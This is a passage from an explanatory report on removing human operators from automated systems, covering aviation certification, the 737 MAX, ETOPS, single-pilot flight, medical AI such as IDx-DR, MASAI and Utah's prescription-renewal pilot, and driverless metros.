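The target therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. An aircraft with 100 such conditions could meet it and still have a catastrophic systems failure once every 10 million hours, not counting accidents caused by weather or crew mistakes. The number 100 was only an assumption. The FAA keeps the target because aircraft built to it and its accompanying design rules have had an acceptable service record.

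Less serious failures may happen more often.

| Rating | What the failure could do | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Make the crew's work much harder, perhaps injure people | About 1 per 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Overwhelm the crew, or kill or seriously injure a few people | About 1 per 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Kill several people, usually destroying the aircraft | About 1 per billion |

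Engineers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however low the estimated probability, and with rare exceptions no single failure may be catastrophic. They therefore install backups, keep each one away from the part it replaces so that one fire can't disable both, and check the backups often enough to find hidden faults.

In an FAA example, a main system fails once per million hours, and its backup is broken without anyone knowing a thousandth of the time. Both will be out of action together about once per billion hours. Engineers can measure each part's failure rate separately, so they don't have to wait a billion hours to see both fail. But multiplying the rates works only if the failures are independent. Two computers with the same software fault may fail at the same moment, so the FAA treats such failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

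When complex software has too many possible states to test, manufacturers rely on development assurance, in which they check that the requirements are complete and correct and that the design meets them. The checks are more rigorous where a mistake could have worse consequences. They make mistakes less likely but don't measure how many remain.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

These methods suit parts that break in familiar ways. They give much less protection if engineers are wrong about what happens after a part breaks, as Boeing was with the 737 MAX.

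The aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up when it was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measured the angle. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, Boeing rated the danger of MCAS activating when it shouldn't as "major" because it expected pilots to notice the movement and counteract it.

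That rating allowed the failure to happen 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. It also meant Boeing didn't have to do a more rigorous analysis, according to the Indonesian accident report quoted by AirInsight. If Boeing had rated the failure catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited relying on one sensor.

Boeing tested its assumption in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would and watching how pilots responded. But it didn't simulate a faulty sensor, which in flight would also shake the captain's control column to warn of a stall and trigger alerts about airspeed and altitude. The test pilots therefore didn't have to deal with several problems at once, as a real crew would.

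On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave a false reading soon after take-off from Jakarta. This set off MCAS, an automated flight-control system, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered it each time until the last few, and all 189 people on board died. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing had followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but these pilots took longer. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, and 157 people died.

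Investigators found that a replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft hadn't been calibrated properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Boeing later said that MCAS would compare both sensors, as World of Aviation reported. But the main error was about people, and a more accurate estimate of how often sensors fail wouldn't have exposed it. Uber made a similar mistake in Tempe when it left emergency braking to an operator who wasn't looking.

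In its 2024 guidance, the FAA tells manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise a warning and can respond in time, using a simulator if necessary. But the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error. If specialists judge that the warning is clear and the workload reasonable, manufacturers may assume in their analysis that the pilots succeed. A manufacturer that wants to remove a pilot therefore can't look up how much safety the aircraft would lose, because the analysis includes no failure rate for the crew.

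### How twin-engine aircraft earned longer routes

Aviation regulators have relaxed other safeguards when they could measure how much those safeguards improved safety. American rules long kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport because regulators assumed they were less safe than aircraft with three or four engines. According to the FAA, very reliable new twins undermined that assumption in the 1980s. In 1985 the agency began allowing routes up to 120 minutes from an airport, and TWA flew a Boeing 767 from Boston to Paris under the new rule. The FAA extended the limit to 180 minutes in 1988.

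Pilots and airlines call these permissions ETOPS. The FAA's *AC 120-42B* (2008) measures the time at the speed the aircraft can fly with one engine stopped. Under the FAA's *Appendix K*, engines of the same type on the same model of aircraft must normally run for a total of at least 250,000 hours in service worldwide before approval, and their shutdown rate over the past 12 months must be low enough. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, gives the rates the fleet must then maintain for the longer routes.

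| Longest permitted diversion | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Flight hours per double shutdown (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 100 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | About 420 million |
| Over 180 minutes (240 in this estimate) | 0.01 | 1.25 billion |

The estimates in the last column assume that engines fail independently and that every diversion takes the maximum time. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, one of an aircraft's two engines stops about once per 10,000 flight hours. The other then has a one in 10,000 chance of stopping during a two-hour diversion, so both stop on the same flight about once per 100 million hours. Each longer diversion requires more reliable engines, and the improvement more than makes up for the extra time.

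This record was good evidence because shutdowns are common enough to count but rarely kill anyone. A fleet at the limit of 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours would have about 12 in 250,000 engine-hours. Defense Daily calculated that even at the much lower rate of 0.01, about one in 6,200 eight-hour flights would have a shutdown. The count also includes shutdowns that ended in a safe landing, whereas a robotaxi's crash record leaves out the errors that its supervisor caught.

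The record had to come largely from the aircraft in question. The FAA can accept fewer than 250,000 hours if the manufacturer has relevant experience with another aircraft, but the manufacturer still needs significant experience with this one. Fleets approved for 120 minutes also have to improve, because their limit falls to 0.02 once all their operators have made the fixes the FAA requires.

The weakest assumption in the estimate is that the engines fail independently, since running out of fuel would stop both. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) deals separately with fuel exhaustion, cargo fires and loss of cabin pressure. Supporters told AOPA, an American pilots' association, that twin-engine aircraft on these routes were safer than aircraft with more engines, partly because they had additional backup systems and special maintenance. If so, the good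 record depended partly on the conditions attached to the permission, and an airline that dropped the extra maintenance couldn't count on the same engine shutdown rate.

### One pilot in the cruise

The value of a second pilot is hard to measure, because many of the mistakes one pilot catches for the other are never recorded. In 2017 the aircraft makers Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to examine whether airliners could fly with one pilot. Airbus also worked with the airline Cathay Pacific on long flights with a single pilot in the cockpit for most of the trip, and hoped to have them in service by 2025, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*.

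*Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), a study commissioned by EASA, assesses the risks of two crew arrangements. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs), two pilots handle take-off and landing but take turns resting during the cruise. In single-pilot operations (SiPOs), one person flies the whole trip.

AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the hazards that today's cockpits couldn't adequately control:

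- The pilot at the controls may become incapacitated. Someone or something then has to notice and wake the resting pilot, who needs time to understand what the aircraft is doing.
- A tired pilot may become drowsy. Cruise involves long periods of monitoring, which people do badly, and nobody else is in the cockpit to notice.
- Nobody cross-checks the pilot's work. If the pilot enters the wrong altitude, the automation may follow it perfectly.

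The study concluded that a level of safety equivalent to that of two pilots "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). EASA was in effect applying the railway rule that a new system must be at least as safe as the one it replaces, which is a demanding test when the existing system already works very well. The finding doesn't show that flying with one pilot would be more dangerous, or by how much.

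EASA postponed its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*), then paused work on new rules. Before it reconsiders, it wants cockpits that can manage the pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic backups, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. Forbes BiH reported in February 2026 that a working group was still exploring the idea.

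Supporters of smaller crews argue that little happens during the cruise on a long flight. Airlines would save on wages and training, and would need fewer pilots at a time when they struggle to hire them. Supporters also point out that a cockpit in the 1950s might hold a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, and that three of those jobs have since disappeared.

Machines took over most of what the navigator, engineer and radio operator did, but this history is a weaker argument for removing the second pilot than it looks. The second pilot's job includes noticing the first pilot's errors and taking over if necessary, and EASA found that machines can't yet do this well enough.

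Pilots' unions call single-pilot flying a gamble with safety. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, accepts that automation can make a two-pilot crew safer, but says it can't make up for the loss of one of them. It also worries about workload and security. The unions have an interest in protecting jobs, and manufacturers in selling aircraft, but the Lion Air case gives some support to the unions' argument that an extra pilot improves safety. The day before the crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, disconnected the motor that moved the tail, and landed safely. A third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit seems to have been crucial, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 Max design* (2019).

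One flight can't show how often an extra pilot helps, and two pilots couldn't save either of the flights that crashed. But the third pilot didn't have to handle the controls and so could think about the problem. A second pilot can sometimes do the same while the first keeps the aircraft level.

### Jets that lost their second pilot

Some small jets certified for two pilots have flown for decades with one. The FAA began granting exemptions for certain Cessna Citations in 1984, according to aerokurier's *Single Pilot-Verbot für Cessna Citation-Modelle* (2026). In September 2026 the agency announced that it would stop issuing them and cancel those still in force.

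After reviewing 18 years of accidents, the FAA estimated that Citation jets designed for two pilots but flown by one had accidents about twice as often as similar Citations certified for one pilot, according to the National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026). Both groups had a single pilot, so the figure doesn't compare one pilot with two. It suggests that flying alone is riskier in a cockpit designed for two, although the two groups may also have differed in age, use and pilot training.

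The exemptions let pilots fly alone only if they met special training and testing conditions, but the FAA found incomplete records, training in devices the exemptions didn't allow, and falsified checks. It had already cancelled or refused to extend the exemptions of 13 of the 14 organisations that held them under one set of rules. The agency also mentioned two Citation crashes in 2025 that together killed 13 people on board, but investigators haven't determined the cause of either.

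For ETOPS, the FAA required an engine shutdown rate that it could check every month against the world fleet, but for the Citation exemptions it relied on paperwork from the people who trained and tested the pilots. It began a thorough review only in 2024, forty years after the first exemptions. Training that is used to justify removing a person needs regular inspection.

### When the alternative is no pilot

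In a small aircraft with one pilot, passengers usually can't land if the pilot collapses. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, sells a system called Autoland for this emergency. Once a passenger presses a button or the system activates itself, it flies the aircraft to an airport and lands. King Air Magazine notes that an industry award described it as the first certified system of its kind.

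Garmin Autoland's first confirmed use in an emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air B200 lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, and the system landed it safely near Denver. Early reports suggested that the crew had been incapacitated, but the operator said that both pilots remained conscious and capable, according to Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane but Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025). heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports that the pilots put on oxygen masks and chose to leave the system on.

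The landing showed that Autoland could work outside tests, but one success is very little evidence of how often it will. Even a system that failed half the time would have a 50% chance of succeeding on a single attempt. The pilots could probably also have taken over, so this wasn't a case where nobody else could fly the plane.

Autoland can be worth having as a backup even if it is much less reliable than an airliner. Suppose a lone pilot collapses once per million flight hours, and the plane would then crash and kill everyone on board without help. A system that landed safely nine times out of ten would prevent 90% of those crashes. If a pilotless aircraft used the same system for every landing, it would crash on one flight in ten.

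The threshold is lower only when the system is the last resort. If it wrongly took over from a healthy pilot once per 100,000 hours, and the pilot couldn't switch it off, it would cause one crash per million hours, more than the 0.9 it would prevent. Designers of an emergency system can therefore accept some failed landings, but they must make unwanted activations very rare or easy to cancel.

An airline that used automatic landing to justify removing its second pilot would also raise the reliability threshold, because the alternative would be a second pilot who could land the plane. If airline pilots collapsed at the same invented rate of once per million hours, the system would have to land safely in 999 of every 1,000 such emergencies to reach one crash per billion hours. Engineers might eventually achieve that, but the system still wouldn't replace the second pilot's cross-checking, because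 it would act only after a pilot collapsed and wouldn't catch a healthy pilot's mistakes.

Automatic landing might be more useful with both pilots still on board. A loss of cabin pressure can incapacitate both pilots at once, so the second pilot is a poor backup in that emergency.

### Passenger aircraft without a pilot

China has certified a small passenger aircraft that carries no pilot. The EH216-S, from the Chinese company EHang, is electric and takes off vertically. It holds Chinese certificates for its design, production and airworthiness, according to EHang's *EH216-S Completes Central Asia’s First Pilotless Human-Carrying eVTOL Flight* (2026). Two operators received permission in March 2025 to carry passengers in it.

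The service has grown cautiously since then. In June 2026, EHang (2026) said both operators were still running internal trials while they met further requirements for selling tickets to the public. By the company's count, the two had completed more than 3,000 flights without an accident. By September EHang had flown more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in Hefei, but *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (2026) still described commercial service as a future step.

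"Pilotless", like "driverless", means only that nobody on board is operating the vehicle. In May 2026 the Chinese aviation authority issued training requirements for remote pilots of large unmanned aircraft. EHang says the requirements will cover its ground crews, but in June it was still waiting for approval to start the training.

The aircraft's flights are also simpler than an airliner's. On demonstration flights in Hong Kong, it followed pre-programmed routes at low altitude, according to EHang (2026). The first flights planned in Kazakhstan are tourist trips of 5 to 30 minutes. On a short fixed route, the operator can check the weather and the landing sites before take-off, while an airliner may have to divert while still hours from its destination.

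Xinhua's *Ride the Future｜Passengers share* (2026) put the total at nearly 100,000 flights in 23 countries. If those flights averaged ten minutes and none ended in a serious accident, the 3/*n* formula would rule out only serious accident rates above about one per 5,600 flight hours. The target for all of Concorde's systems together was about 1,800 times stricter.

EHang therefore has to rely mostly on design, redundancy and analysis to make its case to regulators, as airliner manufacturers do. EASA plans to apply the one-in-a-billion target to each catastrophic failure condition in electric aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. For an aircraft without a pilot, the manufacturer can't assume that someone in the cockpit will recognise a bad sensor and correct for it. It must show that the aircraft can do this itself,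 or that a person on the ground can do it in time.

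## When may a medical system act without a clinician?

Researchers can measure a medical system's unsupervised error rate before anyone relies on it. They can give the same scan to the software and to specialists, compare the answers, and treat the patient as the specialists advise. Car companies can't do this on public roads. Medical researchers can also run randomised trials that directly compare the existing arrangement to one with fewer clinicians.

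### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and eventually cause blindness. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that systematic screening prevents 95% of vision loss, but eye doctors are scarce and many patients never get an examination.

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI system in any medical specialty. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retinas. No doctor reads the photographs before the software decides whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy and so needs to see a specialist.

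*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial on which the authorisation was based. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy. Certified photographers also took wider and more detailed images of each patient's eyes, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. The researchers treated these grades as the correct answers, so the software had to match experts who had better images than it did.

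The trial's two main measures were sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test clears. Before the trial, the researchers set thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The software achieved a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, and could use the images of 96.1% of patients.

| Per 1,000 patients with usable images | 23.8% have the disease, as in the trial | 10% have the disease |
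|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the software flags | 208 | 87 |
| Patients with the disease whom it misses | 30 | 13 |
| Patients without the disease whom it flags | 71 | 84 |
| Patients without the disease whom it clears | 691 | 816 |
| Share of flagged patients who have the disease | 75% | 51% |

The software is equally accurate in both columns, but in the healthier group about half of its referrals are false alarms. A clinic therefore needs to know how common the disease is among its own patients before it can predict how many unnecessary referrals the software will make.

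Only 198 people in the trial had the disease, so the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%. The measured sensitivity passed the threshold, but the true value could be slightly below it.

Software that misses 30 of 238 cases can still find more of them than a perfect specialist if more patients take its test. If only half of the patients sent to the specialist went, the specialist would find 119 cases, while the software would find 208 if everyone took the test during a routine visit. A gain like this seems realistic for at least some patients. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a randomised trial in which an autonomous system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. Flagged patients still have to see a specialist for treatment, though, so some of the benefit may be lost if they don't go.

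An error also causes harm more slowly than one on the road, where a robotaxi that fails to detect a pedestrian may kill them within seconds. Medical societies recommend an eye examination every year, so a later test may catch a case that the software missed.

The maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract in place of the clinicians who use it, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls "innovative but exceptional". This gives the company a financial reason to keep the error rate low and spares family doctors the blame for a diagnosis they aren't trained to make, but it helps a patient only if someone discovers the mistake.

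The maker now sells the system as LumineticsCore and reports that more than 1,000 clinics have used it, but that number doesn't measure its accuracy. If no specialist examines the patients the software clears, nobody quickly learns which of them have the disease. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* identifies this loss of feedback as a drawback of removing the clinician. A clinic could regain some of that feedback by sending a random sample of cleared patients' images to a specialist. At the trial's rates, a sample of 500 patients would include about 21 missed cases.

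When the maker wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera, it ran another study rather than assume that the old camera's results would apply. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* explains that the new camera takes one image per eye instead of two and captures less of the retina. In 2023 the company enrolled patients at eight primary care sites and registered the study's endpoints publicly. It paid for the study itself.

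### Letting software report only the clearest cases

A hospital can also remove the clinician from some cases and keep one for the rest. Chest X-rays suit this approach because many show nothing wrong. The software reports an X-ray only when it is highly confident that the image is normal, and sends every other image to a radiologist.

Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*. They ran a commercial program on the X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals, and specialists in chest imaging judged which ones were abnormal. The program cleared 130 as normal. The specialists judged 120 of those normal but found abnormalities in the other ten, one of them critical.

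The program missed fewer than 1% of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays. But nearly 8% of the X-rays it cleared were abnormal, and that error rate matters more to a patient who has just received an automatic "normal" report. Even so, the program compared well with ordinary practice. The radiologists' original reports had identified only about 72% of the abnormal X-rays, although some radiologists may have chosen not to mention old or trivial findings.

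The program achieved this by leaving most of the work to people. It cleared only 8.5% of all X-rays and 28% of the normal ones. It probably saved an even smaller share of radiologists' time, since a plainly normal X-ray is quick to read. A clinic with healthier patients could clear a larger share of its X-rays automatically. A hospital could also lower the confidence the program needs to clear an X-ray, but the program would then miss more disease.

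The study was retrospective, so no patient went home because of the program's answer. It also shows that removing the clinician in this way depends on the program's ability to identify hard cases, much as a Level 4 car must detect that it is about to leave its operating conditions.

### Replacing one of two readers

In standard breast screening in Sweden, two radiologists read every mammogram. The randomised MASAI trial tested whether software could replace one of them for most women. It assigned about 106,000 women either to standard double reading or to an arrangement in which software first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists also saw the software's analysis, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

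The researchers checked safety partway through. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.1 under double reading. The difference could have been due to chance, but the result was good evidence that radiologists with AI support weren't finding fewer cancers. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

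*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the later results as 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. It would have fallen by 50% if only one radiologist had read each woman's scan, so roughly 12% of women must still have had two readers.

Finding more cancers doesn't always help, because some would never have caused harm. The expert panel notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them was useful. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which appear between a clear result and the next screening. If the software had led radiologists to overlook dangerous tumours, this number should have risen.

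The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI support. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI support may not have prevented any. But the researchers designed the trial to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI support, and the result met that standard. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI support, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

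This is stronger evidence for removing a person than any robotaxi company has, because the researchers assigned women at random and then waited to see who developed cancer. But a human still read every mammogram, and the trial doesn't support removing that reader too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined the software version MASAI used, which gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. If the software alone had cleared everyone with a lower score, about one in eight of these cancers would have been missed.

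A newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the detected cancers, which would cut the loss to about one in 15. But both versions gave that score to only about 45% of interval cancers.

### When the doctor makes the answer worse

In MASAI, radiologists working with software got better results than radiologists working alone. Other clinicians have gained much less from AI advice, and have sometimes done worse than the AI alone.

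*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) gave 50 American doctors up to six written cases and scored their diagnostic reasoning. Half could consult GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, as well as their usual references. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with GPT-4 could have matched its score by copying its answers, so they must often have ignored good advice or failed to get it.

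The comparison favoured the machine. Someone had already examined each patient and written down the relevant facts, which is a large part of a doctor's job. The researchers wrote careful instructions for GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the doctors had no training in how to question it. With only six cases, the 16-point advantage had a confidence interval from 2 to 30 points. GPT-4 is also several generations old. A newer model might do better alone, but doctors might also have learned to use these models better.

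How much AI helps clinicians seems to depend a lot on the task. *Augmentation or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where the software points to something in an image that the clinician can then look at. A written diagnosis that conflicts with the clinician's own is harder to check. This fits the pooled experiments described earlier, in which adding a person lowered performance on tasks where the AI was better.

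A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a doctor's signature makes a system safer, nor should it remove the doctor because of the system's results on a written exam. It could instead have doctors and software handle the same real cases and find out whose corrections were right, which is roughly what Utah set out to do with prescriptions.

### Utah's automatic prescription renewals

In October 2025 Utah signed an agreement with the company Doctronic that lets an AI system renew prescriptions. Patients prove their identity and photograph their current prescription, and the system checks the prescription against pharmacy records. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent tests. If the renewal fits clinical guidelines, the system can approve another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. Otherwise it refers the patient to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew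 a controlled substance. The agreement originally covered 192 drugs, including antidepressants and blood thinners.

Accounts differ on how many renewals doctors must check first. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires a doctor to approve each renewal for the first 250 patients. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every renewal once it has gone to the pharmacy. They then review 5% to 10% of later renewals. But Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported, when the service launched in January, that doctors had to check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class.

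According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the first phase used to end after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of drugs moves to the next phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

This is a sensible change, but 250 renewals are still too few to rule out rare errors. If doctors check 250 renewals and find no dangerous errors, they can use the 3/*n* formula to rule out only error rates above 1.2%, or 12 per 1,000. A system that made one dangerous error per 1,000 renewals would have a 78% chance of making none in the first 250. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, doctors would have to check 30,000 renewals without finding a dangerous error.

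The agreement sorts the drugs into nine classes. If the state uses these classes as its groups, doctors will check at least 2,250 renewals before all the groups advance. If none of those renewals is dangerous, the checks would rule out an overall rate of dangerous renewals above about 0.13%, provided the checked renewals have the same mix of drugs as later ones. For each group alone, the checks would still only rule out a rate above 1.2%, and individual drugs might get very few checks. For example, the class for inflammation and pain includes both ibuprofen and asthma inhalers, so a group could qualify mostly through checks of its most popular drugs.

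Doctronic's evidence before the launch was also indirect. It cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its treatment plans matched the doctors' in 99.2% of cases, but treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a long-term drug is still safe. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study.

### What the first results show

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and the doctors thought 31% of those referrals were overcautious.

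Per 1,000 requests, that means 720 recommendations to renew, of which doctors would have held back about 65. Without a doctor, those 65 patients would have received their drugs immediately, and most would probably have been fine. The state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, written about three months after the launch, reports no serious safety incidents and says Doctronic rated the risk in each disagreement as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. But a doctor had to authorise every prescription during that time, so the lack of incidents is evidence about the supervised system.

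Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also gives a higher figure of 97%, the share of all recommendations in which at least one doctor approved the renewal after a second doctor reviewed the cases the first had held back. This shows that some of the disagreement was between doctors, and the same point appears in slides from the State of Utah. But the second doctor apparently reviewed only those cases, so the second review could only raise the figure. A second doctor might also have objected to some renewals that the first approved.

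The agreement lists measures such as how often the system agrees with doctors, but it sets no pass marks for them and doesn't settle which figure determines whether the system passed. The IDx-DR researchers set their pass marks before they saw any results. Utah now does the same for newer pilots in which AI starts a treatment, requiring the AI to agree with doctors at least 95% of the time. Doctronic would meet that requirement only if the 97% figure counted rather than the 91% figure.

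The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal from the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a symptom, the doctors might not have known it was missing. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office considered whether to require access to patients' health records, and it has since strengthened its records requirements and started an independent evaluation.

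Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would help patients whom the system refers unnecessarily, but the count of checked cases should arguably start again after such a change, as with a robotaxi's software update. Fierce Healthcare also reports that the company plans to check only 10% of cases in the second phase, although the signed agreement requires doctors to review all of the next 1,000 patients' renewals.

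### Who objected, and what changed

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. It argued that a renewal is more than paperwork, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose or notice a new side effect. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out in reply that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. This addressed the fear of immediate harm, but not the board's doubts about later phases.

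The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026). Doctronic can therefore reach the unsupervised stage without the kind of federally reviewed trial that IDx-DR needed.

Liability is also less clear than for IDx-DR. Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted by TechTarget, found the contract vague about whether Doctronic would be accountable for injuries. Every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, but the state agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber. Patients can still sue, and the office says companies must carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves. Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes an approved tool without facing the same scrutiny again.

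Pharmacists will still provide some supervision after doctors stop approving each renewal. They will know when an AI system issued a renewal and can refer it to a doctor. How much this protects patients depends on whether busy pharmacists will question a system that is nearly always right.

The state kept the pilot but dropped two drugs: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills. It also consulted the board before approving a newer pilot, in which Nolla Health uses AI to prescribe acne creams. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that doctors check prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients, then weekly for the next 400. After that, they check at least 10% each month. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, doubts that AI can meet the standards for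 practising alone.

Closely checking 500 patients in Nolla's pilot would rule out only dangerous error rates above 0.6%, so the statistical case is hardly stronger than Doctronic's. The better argument for the pilot is that its worst likely errors are much milder, since the creams' side effects are mostly redness, dryness or peeling. The same number of checks would be far less reassuring for a blood thinner.

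Utah also requires pilots of this kind to report a severe reaction or critical failure within 24 hours and return to full review by doctors. Returning to full review is fairly easy, because a doctor can review prescriptions from anywhere and most patients can wait a few hours for a cream. Restoring supervisors would be harder for a robotaxi company, which would need to find a driver for every car.

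## How did trains, mines and factories remove their operators?

Railways, mines and factories mostly removed their operators by changing the surroundings until a much simpler machine than a robotaxi was safe enough. For example, a driverless metro train doesn't have to recognise a child on the track if walls and platform doors keep children off it. Robotaxi companies try to build a machine that can cope with ordinary streets. They can limit the conditions in which it drives, but they have to choose from the streets that exist.

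### Driverless metros

Railway engineers sort automation into four grades.

| Grade | What the system does | What staff on the train do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enforces speed limits and signals | A driver drives |
| 2 | Accelerates and brakes | A driver watches the track, works the doors and handles emergencies |
| 3 | Does all the driving | An attendant may work the doors and handles emergencies |
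| 4 | Does everything | Nobody needs to be on board |

Several London Underground lines run at grade 2, where an operator still opens and closes the doors, according to NRI Digital. London's Docklands Light Railway runs at grade 3, and attendants close the doors. As with cars, the label doesn't always match the practice. Some metros put an attendant on every train of a grade 4 line to help customers, according to Community of Metros' *Metro Automation*, which summarises research for a group of metro operators.

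The first driverless metro line opened in 1981. By the end of 2023, 60 cities had at least one driverless line, and these lines made up 2,279 of the world's 20,453 kilometres of metro, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) by UITP, the international public transport association. Another study, by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger, counted 1,686 driverless kilometres for the same year, presumably because it classified lines differently. It forecast more than 3,400 kilometres by 2030, according to Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030*.

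Trains, mines and factories could remove their operators because they were separated from the outside world. Trains on the driverless lines in Nuremberg need no cameras to detect people, as *RailGoerl24* (2025) explains. When Paris converted Line 1 to driverless operation, it put doors along the platforms at all 25 stations. Siemens, which supplied the control system, says trains can now run every 85 seconds instead of every 105.

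Metro operators also report favourable results. *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations (UTO) on Productivity and Efficiency* analysed data from 23 lines and found that driverless operation could reduce staff by 30% to 70%. Seven metros reported that driverless lines cost more to build, and two estimated an annual return of 10% to 15% on the investment. The limited reliability data favoured the automated lines, but all of these figures come from questionnaires and interviews with the metros.

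UITP (2021) reports that fully automated lines are usually available 99.1% to 99.9% of the time. A line that runs 20 hours a day would lose about 1 to 11 minutes of service daily. Availability is high partly because the companies running these lines have to maintain their trains better. A driver can sometimes keep a train with a minor fault running, but a driverless train has to come out of service for repair.

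Community of Metros found that driverless lines were generally more reliable than conventional ones, but that incidents on them could be harder to manage. When something goes wrong, control-room staff have to solve from a distance what a driver would have dealt with on the spot. Some metros therefore keep staff on board for a while after a new line opens.

### The train that left backwards

On 1 June 2019, a driverless train on the Kanazawa Seaside Line in Yokohama left its terminus in the wrong direction. About eight seconds later it hit the buffer at the end of the track at about 25 kilometres per hour. The buffer was designed for collisions at up to 10 kilometres per hour. The crash injured 17 of the 25 passengers, 12 of them seriously.

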